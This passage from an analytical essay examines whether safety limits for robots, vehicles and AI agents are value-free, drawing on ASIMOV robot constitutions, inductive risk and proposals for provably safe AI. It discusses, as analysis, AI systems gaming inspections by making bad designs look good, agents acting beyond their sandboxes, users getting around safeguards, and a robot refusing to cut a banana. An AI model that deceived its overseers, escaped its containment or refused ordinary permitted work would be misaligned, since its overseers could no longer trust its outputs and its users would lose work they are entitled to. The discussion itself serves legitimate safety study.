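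With detailed rules, a robot therefore needs to know less about human values, but whoever writes the rules needs that knowledge instead. A factory might want robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital may need them to keep working. Gemini also generated a rule against touching door handles without adult supervision, which would suit some clinics but make no sense in most homes. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said in The Independent's *Google DeepMind launches robot AI* that people could create and modify constitutions to make robots "more aligned with human values". That leaves open whether the owner, the manufacturer or the people near the robot should edit them.

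In a live demonstration, Gemini refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because another rule protected living things. The first refusal shows a lack of common sense that better training could probably fix. The second is not clearly a mistake, since some people object to using animals for food.

The benchmark consists of questions about images and text, so a good score doesn't show that a moving robot would behave well. The team compared 339 constitutions, so luck probably explains part of the best one's lead. They said the constitutions were for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees. They proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reach the robot's low-level controllers. Force and speed limits could stay in place underneath, but the team did not build the complete system.

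### When a model has to apply physical limits

A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests physical limits directly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) drew on ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 to choose the kinds of constraint. In one case, the model is told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and has to point to the objects in an image that the robot can lift safely. Pointing to an object that breaks the constraint counts as a violation.

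The models violated the constraints in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They did much better on written descriptions of accidents, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74 percent. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

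A model can recognize a poisoning risk yet fail to follow a weight limit, because it has to estimate weight from a picture. An ordinary robot controller can measure the load, which is a good reason to leave force and speed limits to sensors and a separate safety system. But a load sensor can't detect that the cup a robot is handing to a child contains hot coffee.

Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason through the constraints before answering, and these outperformed all the general-purpose models tested. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) concludes from this work that physical safety requires targeted training and does not come from scale alone. Smaller models still generally scored lower than larger ones, which matters because robots often need small, fast models.

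The team removed questions on which human raters disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes the cases in which people's values conflict, so even a perfect score may not show how a model would treat the egg.

Google DeepMind has since made stronger claims. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. According to the post, the model can also detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if they come too close, which a dedicated safety function does in a conventional robot cell. Parada says the company combines AI safety methods with traditional physical safety measures, so the older limits apparently stay in place in case the model fails to detect someone.

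According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), DeepMind's own evaluations of Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, found that safe task completion rose by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 43 percent increase could take a robot from 20 percent of tasks to 29, or from 65 percent to 93. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that the developers trained the model to notice people, babies and pets, as well as fire and chemical risks. By including pets, the developers extended protection beyond ISO 12100 to animals that many families care about.

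Other researchers also treat physical limits and judgments about context as separate requirements. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) calls for combining high-level understanding of meaning with low-level, deterministic safety. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests the two requirements separately and evaluates eight vision-language-action models on physical safety. *LEASH* (2026) combines safety gates with a shared safety policy and introduces a benchmark of 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical robot.

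### Whether a longer list of physical rules would be enough

A skeptic could reply that all these harms can be described physically. For example, an engineer could require a robot to keep open containers of liquid at least 30 centimeters to the side of any electronic device and never tilt them by more than 10 degrees. The cup experiment supports this view, because the filter handles only shapes, distances and speeds. Once GPT-4o has answered, the rest of the system doesn't use the reasons for keeping liquid away from a laptop. The swapped test also supports it, since specific rules worked fairly well even when the model's own values favored the wrong choice.

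The ordinary ASIMOV scores are less encouraging. Ten rounds of amendment made the 128 rules based on images about 24 times as long but raised their agreement with people only from 85.6 to 87.7 percent. The amended "good person" rule scored 88.8 percent with less than one three-hundredth of the text. This suggests that extra length alone adds little. But these rules are in everyday language, which a model has to interpret, so the result doesn't rule out a better list of strictly physical rules. The banana example also shows that adding one rule can make a robot worse at an ordinary task.

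The list would also have to be very long. Brunke and colleagues take their object labels from a dataset with 200 categories and use 12 spatial relationships. If a robot could hold any of those objects near any other, someone would have to check 200 × 200 × 12 = 480,000 combinations. At one a minute, that is 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. A company could afford this, and many combinations would be trivial, so the length alone doesn't rule out such a list. But the person checking would have to judge each time whether people would mind the result, and so would supply the same knowledge that GPT-4o supplied in the experiment.

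Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the setting, even when the objects are the same. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg, which is fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. The chainsaw, table and movement could be identical in both cases, so a physical rule would need a separate entry for each setting, and its author would have to know what the people there want done with the table.

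## Whether the record shows that safety can be value-free

A robot needs to know what people want before it can tell whether to pick up a chainsaw, but the force limit on a factory arm works without that knowledge. The value-free reading treats the factory arm as the model case. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Limits on force, speed, distance and place protect people.
2. The machines that enforce these limits do not represent what people want.
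3. If a machine can protect people without representing what they want, then people can specify safe behavior without reference to human values.
4. Therefore, people can specify safe behavior without reference to human values.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

Physics and the pain experiments support the claim that force limits protect people. Accident and fleet records are weaker evidence, because they don't isolate the effect of a single limit.

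Judging whether a force limit protects people also requires deciding which harms count. A limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, for example, probably protects most healthy adults from injury, but it protects only about one in four from pain.

One premise of the argument is that the machines do not represent what people want. This is true of a force-limited arm and a drone with a geofence, but doubtful for the filter that keeps a cup of water away from a laptop, because a model trained on human text proposes the filter's limits. A defender of the argument can restrict it to older machines, but then the conclusion covers only machines with fixed jobs.

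The argument fails because how a machine enforces a limit doesn't show how people chose it. A robot arm can enforce a limit of 140 newtons without any reference to values, even if the committee relied on values to choose 140. Similarly, a childproof cap on a medicine bottle protects toddlers without representing anything, and examining it wouldn't reveal the decision behind it. Yet someone decided how hard the cap should be to open, and so how much trouble to cause patients with arthritis in order to keep toddlers safe.

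The argument does establish the narrower but useful claim that the mechanism can be value-free at runtime. The manufacturer of a robot arm doesn't have to teach the arm what workers want.

A defender of value-free safety could reply that people make choices about every artifact. If that were enough to build in a value judgment, even a thermometer would contain one, because somebody decided that temperature was worth measuring. This is a fair objection to careless versions of the view that safety limits have value judgments built into them. Supporters of that view need to show that values help determine the number chosen for a limit, not just the decision to have one.

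### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, faced the same objection about science. Others had argued that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study and have personal biases. Rudner found these arguments too weak because a critic can reply that scientists choose their problems before the research begins and that good scientists try to limit their biases.

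Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

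Suppose a committee wants to establish that a clamp of a certain force bruises fewer than one person in 1,000. If the true rate is r, the probability that the clamp bruises none of n volunteers is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is one in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 volunteers without a bruise to bring this probability down to 5 percent, and about 4,600 to bring it down to 1 percent. The formula doesn't determine which of these is enough, so the committee has to weigh the harm from a limit that is too high against the cost of testing 1,600 more people. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of significance.

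Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the same problem arises throughout a study, when researchers choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which researchers gave it to rats. Pathologists later re-examined the slides of the rats' livers twice and counted different numbers of tumors. In the last review, in 1990, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote.

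A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers, which leads to weaker regulation. Classing them all as malignant will probably raise some false alarms, which can impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would usually help, but in this study the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could still have inferred the dose.

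How countries interpreted the results mattered even more. The study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so the lack of a clear effect at the lowest dose could mean either that the dose was safe or that the study was too small. Countries that assumed dioxin was safe below some threshold allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

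Robot researchers face similar choices, such as whether to count reddened skin after a blow as an injury. Fraunhofer had no data on neck muscles and produced two estimates that differed by 40 percent. If an estimate is too high, the robot may hurt workers, and if it is too low, the robot is slowed for no benefit.

Douglas argues that values can help researchers decide which errors to risk, but that wanting a limit to be safe is no evidence that it is. She also accepts that the consequences of an error matter little when the error is very unlikely. A technician can measure an arm's stopping time hundreds of times, so estimating it requires hardly any judgment about which errors to risk. Inductive risk therefore strongly supports the view that value judgments are built into the neck limit, but only weakly supports the same view of the stopping time.

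The argument also complicates the procedure in ISO 12100, which separates estimating a risk from evaluating it, because value judgments may enter the estimate as well as the evaluation. Douglas (1998), in *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes that nobody can claim that risk assessment in regulation is value-free either.

### Reporting probabilities instead of limits

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who apply the science weigh the consequences of error and decide what to do. Ernan McMullin later made a similar argument, which Douglas discusses alongside Jeffrey's.

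Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right probability, so the same problem arises again. This isn't very convincing, because a forecaster can be 70 percent confident of rain without first accepting a separate hypothesis about her own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to object to Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She considers the form in which they must report their results and the difference between private and public decisions.

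Douglas's reply to Jeffrey and McMullin is stronger. By the time a probability reaches the public, researchers have already chosen methods and decided how to treat doubtful data, and policymakers never see those choices. People also treat scientists as authorities and act on what they say, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable harm from their errors.

The Mainz pain study came close to the division of labor Jeffrey wanted, because the researchers measured the thresholds and the standards committee chose the limits. A committee could go further and publish the share of people who feel pain at each force. Using the Fraunhofer figures for a clamp on the back of the hand, it could report that about 44 percent of people would feel pain at 100 newtons and 73 percent at the current limit of 140.

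But a manufacturer can't determine from a curve alone whether a robot complies. If the committee published only the curve, each integrator would have to choose a limit, and integrators benefit from faster robots without risking their own hands. Setting a limit in a standard is a public decision in Steele's sense, because the limit applies to everyone who works beside the arm, while an adult deciding how much pain to risk for herself is making a private one.

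The curve would also contain judgments, because researchers had to decide whom to test and what share of men to assume. A committee therefore can't do its job by reporting probabilities alone. But it could publish the curve beside the limit and explain why it chose that point, so readers could disagree with the choice without disputing the data.

### Safety as a partly evaluative concept

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel, for example, describes it as causing suffering and also condemns it. The philosopher Niklas Möller applied this idea to risk and safety in *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009). The idea fits the standards' definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

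Möller has also argued, partly with Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, that safety involves more than low risk. In *Safety and decision-making*, Möller (2006) says that a definition based on risk alone can't fully explain common principles of safety engineering, because engineers also try to reduce uncertainty. Suppose two robots are each estimated to injure someone once in a million hours, but one estimate comes from years of records and the other from a rough calculation. Most engineers would want a larger safety margin for the second robot, but the estimates don't determine how much larger it should be.

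Once a committee has set the tolerable risk and the margin, whether a robot is safe is a matter of fact, as a defender of the value-free reading can point out. Inspectors use the word "safe" in this way, but they can do so only because the committee has already made value judgments in setting the risk and the margin.

### Why some researchers want AI without human models

The dispute has practical consequences for AI safety because Kumar and Garrabrant propose developing more systems that work without human models. Their proposal is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Their main reason is that people need to check an AGI's work independently.

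In one thought experiment, an AGI designs a city's transit system. Engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the AGI knows a great deal about transit and nothing about how people judge designs, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that look better than they are.

If one design in ten is good, and inspectors approve 90 percent of good designs and 5 percent of bad ones, then two-thirds of the approved designs are good. But if the system has learned to make bad designs so persuasive that inspectors approve 90 percent of them too, only one approved design in ten is good, the same share as without any inspection.

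A force gauge provides the kind of independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant want. A conventional robot arm has no information about the technician holding the gauge, so it can't learn to press gently only during inspections. The check is still not fully independent, because a manufacturer may keep adjusting a design until it happens to pass. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem but think it creates a weaker bias than a system that models its inspectors would.

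Their second reason is that bugs may be more dangerous in a system that models human preferences. A programming error that reverses a system's goal may make a puzzle solver solve puzzles badly, but it could make a system that models human preferences pursue what people most want to avoid. OpenAI once made this kind of mistake while training a language model on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward but left the text fluent, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit material that raters had been told to score very low. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good model of human psychology would help a system manipulate people, and that other parties could control a system by threatening what it values.

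They also worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, or might contain a process with its own goals, though they consider the added risk from such processes small. Neither concern applies to a table of pain thresholds.

One critic thought the argument about manipulation went too far. The critic pointed out that a police analyst might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that it was close to planning the perfect crime. Garrabrant later explained that he was thinking about how well people could supervise a system. They may learn to tell whether it is reasoning about physics or about people, but they would find it much harder to tell helpful reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning.

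Factory robots are a weaker precedent than they first appear. They are easy to audit partly because they don't model people's preferences, but also because they do so little.

### What a constraint leaves undecided

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that systems without human models would lose too much usefulness. He said that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviors a system has to choose between.

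Suppose a household robot has 1,024 possible plans for the afternoon and its owner wants exactly one. The robot needs ten bits of information to identify it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A safety rule that excludes half the plans provides one bit and leaves 512. A stricter rule that excludes 90 percent provides about 3.3 bits and still leaves roughly 100 plans, most of which the owner would dislike. Shah also worried that a limit on side effects strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the system from doing anything.

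The industrial arm does useful work even though its safety rules supply little information about what people want, because a programmer supplied the rest at design time by telling it where to weld. A robot that accepts open-ended requests has to get that information while it is running, either from its user or from a model of what people usually want.

Traffic rules have the same weakness when they only forbid things. Under RSS, for example, drivers must wait for others to give them the right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that if nobody ever gives way, everyone can obey this rule while traffic stands still. They therefore add a duty for the drivers as a group to let someone go. They don't specify in their formal version who that should be, so the drivers or the law still have to decide.

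Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of Shah's point. They say it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, or how to turn a vague request into a precise task without such models. They also accept that explicit goals usually leave out things people care about. They call for more research into the approach because few people were working on it, but say their arguments are not decisive.

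In a later conversation, Shah and Garrabrant disagreed less than their first exchange suggested. Shah thought the task mostly determines how much a system needs to model people. He supported steering AI toward work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he still expected human oversight to matter more for safety. His distinction would group a robot welder, but not a robot carer, with physics and engineering.

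### Human concepts and partial preferences

Another objection was that people can't remove human concerns from a system's concepts. A method for limiting side effects needs a rule for which changes count. A robot vacuum moves thousands of grains of dust and one earring, and only the earring matters to the owner, but physics alone doesn't single it out. The critic who raised the objection thought that perhaps only the concepts of quantum physics were free of human concerns.

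Safety rules for machines contain many concepts that involve value judgments. "Road user" is one, as the debate about including animals showed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this distinction fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

Defenders of the proposal answered that their goal was to avoid particular hazards, not to be independent of human concepts. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only quantum physics is wrong for their purpose. This is a good answer, because a robot arm can't use a table of pain thresholds to deceive anyone, even though the table contains a lot of information about people. For Kumar and Garrabrant's purposes, what a machine could do with its information about people matters more than whether it has any.

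However, the answer doesn't support the value-free reading, because explaining why some human information in a machine is harmless assumes that the information is there.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that most methods for limiting an AI's impact, or for keeping it interruptible, need at least a partial specification of human preferences. A partial preference compares a few options and leaves most other questions open. A force limit that allows 100 newtons on a worker's hand but not 200 expresses this kind of preference. It doesn't settle whether the robot should be in the workshop, what it should build, or who should lose a job to it.

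This explains why both readings of the factory arm seem plausible. The limit reflects so little of what people want that it can look like pure physics, especially since almost everyone would prefer the gentler push. People start to disagree when the gentler push has a drawback, such as a slower production line.

### Driving without machine ethics

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that an automated vehicle needs no moral reasoning of its own. They say that machines process symbols without understanding them, so a car can't grasp an idea such as dignity. But a machine's actions can still matter morally. Their example is a coffee machine that decides whom to serve. If it serves young men and never old women, people will rightly call this discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or gender.

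They conclude that designers have to build the restrictions in. In their scheme, everyone near the car has a claim to safety, and designers give each claim a weight, called a valence. Designers also choose a profile, a rule for what to do when the car can't satisfy every claim. One profile protects the person whose claim has the strongest valence, unless this puts the passenger at severe risk.

If every available action leads to a collision, the car estimates the harm to each person k as

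hₖ = cₖ |Δvₖ|,

where Δvₖ is the change in the person's velocity and cₖ reflects how vulnerable that type of road user is. It then averages over the possible outcomes of each action to get the expected harm. The numbers below are invented:

| Action | Passenger's expected harm | Pedestrian's expected harm | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Brake and steer toward a wall | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

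The software only does arithmetic, but the result depends on the profile and valences it uses. A utilitarian profile, which minimizes total harm, makes the car brake in a straight line. A profile based on John Rawls's theory of justice minimizes the largest harm, provided everyone else's stays below a danger threshold, so the car steers toward the wall. The utilitarian car also steers toward the wall if the pedestrian's valence is more than one and a half times the passenger's.

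Evans and colleagues are right that the car needs no moral understanding to follow these rules. Their argument doesn't depend on whether machines can understand anything, because a car that understood dignity could still follow rules that people wrote. But "without ethics" describes only the car, since they say their approach moves moral agency to the designers, manufacturers and other people responsible for the car. They also say that implementing a moral theory in software is easier than choosing one and justifying it to society.

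The choice of valences shows how much those people have to decide. Evans and colleagues let valences depend on features such as age, gender and type of road user, guided by studies of what the public accepts, though they warn against simply copying social prejudice. Geisslinger and colleagues left age and gender out of their planner's estimates of harm. Both teams keep moral reasoning out of the car, but only Evans and colleagues would let designers give children extra protection because of their age.

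The valences also affect ordinary driving. The car keeps a greater distance from someone with a stronger claim, or slows down near them, even when no crash is likely. This is another case in which a machine represents no individual preferences but still applies human values at runtime, here as a ranking of whose safety counts for more.

### Judgments the machine cannot change

The most promising middle position accepts that safety limits contain value judgments and treats this as an advantage. If people make the judgments beforehand, others can read and object to them, and the machine can't change them to suit its task. In a related point, Evans and colleagues call the choice of valences and profiles an entry point for human control that people should keep reviewing.

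The record supports the claim about machines best. On an arm such as the UR7e, only a person with the password can change the safety settings. Some evidence supports the claim about written rules too. When researchers told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad, long lists of specific rules kept most of its answers in line with people's judgments. The test used only images and text, but it suggests that detailed rules can constrain a model whose values have gone wrong.

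Public scrutiny is less reliable. Anyone with a copy of the standard can read the force limits, but ISO/IEC Guide 51 doesn't require committees to explain them. Waymo's rule against holding up buses was also a value judgment that people wrote into software in advance, but the public learned of it from a recall filing.

Also, people who can object to a limit can't always change it. One expert asked for animals to be counted as road users, and Austin schools asked Waymo to pause, but neither could decide the outcome.

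Limits written in advance are also crude, because a committee sets one number for every factory and can't consult each worker. A worker with a nerve disorder may need a gentler robot than the table requires. A machine that learned her preferences could adapt, but it would then have the kind of human model that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

Engineers could reduce this conflict by letting the machine adapt only by becoming more cautious. The arm might learn to slow down or keep its distance when a particular worker is nearby, but it could never press harder than the committee's fixed limit of 140 newtons. If what it learned about her was wrong, it would waste time or be less gentle than she wanted, but it would stay within that limit. A technician could still check the limit with a gauge, without trusting anything the arm had learned.

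## Whether limits set in advance can protect people from open-ended AI

A technician can check a force limit with a gauge because force is what bruises the hand. AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They mostly affect people in ways other than physical force. An agent might write code for a hospital's appointment system, advise people about their health or savings, or pay a company's suppliers. To limit such an agent in advance, a developer first has to find something to measure.

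### Five conditions behind the physical limits

The robot and vehicle cases suggest five conditions under which limits on force, speed, distance and place work. The list is inferred from those cases, and others might divide it differently.

1. Harm reaches people through a channel that engineers can measure, such as energy entering a body.
2. The machine has a safe state.
3. It works in a bounded setting.
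4. Its designers can foresee the main hazards.
5. People survive most accidents, and engineers revise the limits afterwards.

Money is easy to measure, so the payment agent can have something like a force limit. Its owner can cap spending at £5,000 a day, and the bank can refuse anything above that without knowing what a payment is for. The cap has to cover the total, because a limit of £200 per payment would still allow 500 payments, or £100,000. Code is harder to limit. A computer can count the files an agent changes, but one wrong character may cancel every appointment, while changes to a thousand files may do no damage. With advice, there is hardly anything to count. In an example from *Human-AI Safety*, a chatbot tells a child who is preparing food to take a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The same words would have been harmless if the child had picked a glass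 bowl.

All three agents can stop, but stopping isn't always safe. A payment agent that halts on payday leaves people without wages, and a coding agent that halts while moving patient records leaves them split between two systems. If someone describes chest pain and the adviser goes silent, that person may lose valuable time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for proving AI systems safe, calls for each system to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. For payments, the backup could be a clerk with a list of regular bills, but it is less clear what could take over a conversation.

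A fence keeps a robot arm's mistakes within a few meters, but a flaw that a coding agent leaves in a popular program can reach every computer that installs it. Developers can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to outside systems. But in 2026, AI agents under test acted outside the boundaries that their developers intended. People therefore need evidence that a sandbox will contain an agent before they rely on it as they would on a fence.

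Engineers know from decades of experience how robot arms crush, trap and strike people. An open-ended agent, however, receives tasks its designers never considered, and some users deliberately try to make it misbehave, which few people do with a welding robot. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The payment agent's potential harms are easier to anticipate, because accountants already know the common kinds of fraud and error.

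The last condition, learning from accidents, has a long history in engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Nobody could overlook a collapsed bridge, and the damage stayed in one place. Someone usually notices a wrong payment too, and can often recover the money. Bad financial advice may go unnoticed for decades, because a saver doesn't know what she would have earned with better advice. If an AI helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, people might not get a chance to revise the limit.

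### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The payment agent meets most of these conditions and the adviser meets very few, so researchers who want to protect people from open-ended AI have to find substitutes for the missing conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

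Suppose an AI schedules power stations for a grid that runs at 50 hertz. The specification might require at least a 99.999 percent probability that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for the next hour. The world model contains equations for how the frequency responds to supply and demand, and a range for how much demand could change in that hour. The verifier has to show that the schedule meets the requirement for every change in demand within that range. The equations come from physics, but the choice of 99.999 percent depends on how many blackouts people would accept in exchange for cheaper electricity.

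Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, which people would ideally settle through collective deliberation. They rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A factory force limit would probably be at level 3, which covers handwritten rules about limited properties. A robot constitution would be at level 2, because a language model has to interpret it. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

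The world model often also has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviors and requiring a proof that covers each of them. As with the protective distance around a robot, someone has to choose which behaviors to include.

### Hardware that demands a proof

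Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, focus on enforcement. They propose computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the chip's specification. Similar checks would control drones, DNA synthesizers and the factories that make the chips.

The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI might have to search an enormous number of possible proofs to find one, but the program that checks it can be short. One checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has only 300 lines of code, so people can inspect all of it and don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.

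Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to ensure that nothing desirable is missing. Society would agree on safety standards, much as regulators set standards for new medicines, and the hardware would enforce them automatically. "Meta-contracts" above the individual rules would govern how people may create or change those rules. One meta-contract might define a voting procedure, and the highest might encode basic human values. This is hard to reconcile with the value-free reading, since a scheme based entirely on mathematical proof still has human values at the top.

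Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that technology companies could capture the governments meant to regulate them. A proof would not help the public in that case, because a chip can enforce a specification that a company wrote for its own benefit as reliably as one that voters chose.

### Human needs as hard limits

Bajcsy and Fisac, who wrote *Human-AI Safety*, ask for a narrower specification. They distinguish values, which an AI should serve as well as it can, from needs, which it must never violate. A violation could mean that someone is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracized or psychologically harmed. They describe four ways to tell a system what counts as a violation:

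| Method | Example | Who supplies the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | The system must not produce racist or illegal content | Society's representatives decide, and designers encode the rule |
| Common sense | Nobody wants to be electrocuted | The AI model, from its training data |
| Direct feedback | A user reports a severe allergy | The user |
| Need reading | A topic distresses a user because of a past trauma | The AI, from the user's behavior |

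Factory rules are the most similar to a robot's force limit. Reading people's needs could protect those who never explain what hurts them, but it requires the kind of psychological model that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

Bajcsy and Fisac then extend the safety filter, with its virtual adversary, from robots to conversations. Write z for the AI's internal representation of the situation and ℓ(z) for the margin of safety, which is negative if a need may have been violated. The value of the starting situation is

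V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviors, of the lowest ℓ(z) that ever occurs.

If V is at least zero, some way of responding keeps the person safe whatever she does within the allowed range.

In the microwave example, suppose the margin is 1 if the child uses a glass bowl and −1 if she uses a metal one. The chatbot can tell her to use "a bowl" or "a microwave-safe bowl". If the designers assume that she follows instructions, the worst case is −1 for the vague reply and 1 for the precise one, so the filter requires the precise reply. If they assume that she may ignore instructions, the worst case is −1 for both. Even refusing to answer might not help, because she could use the microwave anyway. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the designers assume she will follow instructions.

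A more serious problem is that the system may not detect real harm. The theorem guarantees only that the system never enters a state that it classifies as a possible failure. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may make a racist remark and not detect its psychological effect on the user. The chatbot would then hurt someone without violating the guarantee. A technician can calibrate a force sensor that gives wrong readings, but no comparable instrument measures humiliation.

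When Bajcsy and Fisac published their proposal in 2024, engineers had built safety filters only for physical machines. Bajcsy and Fisac expect filters for generative AI to provide only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would remain possible. In Bajcsy's later work with Nakamura, a learned filter meant to prevent candy spills still let some happen, which also suggests caution.

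### What a proof can cover

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can protect people from a superintelligent adversary. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs about computers, but a proof covers only what its formal description includes.

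One critic illustrates the limits of formal verification with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check the logic of its landing computer, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If verification removed all of the software risk and no other risk, the failure rate would fall from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

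Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. The critic argues that a precise prediction would require simulating the virus and the human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety.

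Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps should stay safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of avoiding any error is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and 37 percent over 10,000. One proposal is therefore to deploy some systems for a limited time, then shut them down or move them to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. This works for a power grid that needs a new schedule every hour. It is less useful for a DNA sequence, whose effects continue after the synthesizer has switched off.

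They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. I find this a convincing reason to write the model down. Their other argument is weaker. They say that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so people should also be able to obtain accurate enough models. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. An AI could also predict well in a way nobody can inspect.

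Omohundro agreed with most of the critic's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would help to find proofs, but it would help less to establish what a new virus does to a body, because that takes experiments.

Recent research treats the world model itself as a safety problem. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that a system that predicts accurately can still make unsafe decisions because of errors in observation, planning or execution. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that engineers can analyze formally. Engineers could then measure how closely the symbolic version matches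 the predictive model, but this wouldn't show how accurately the predictive model represents the world.

One older objection seems less damaging. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are already accurate in many domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains.

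The other objection comes from computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, disputes popular summaries that treat this as ruling out complex AI systems without unintended consequences. No procedure can correctly judge every possible program, but a chip that requires proofs of safety doesn't need one. It can reject any program without a proof, including some that are safe.

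### Britain's change of course

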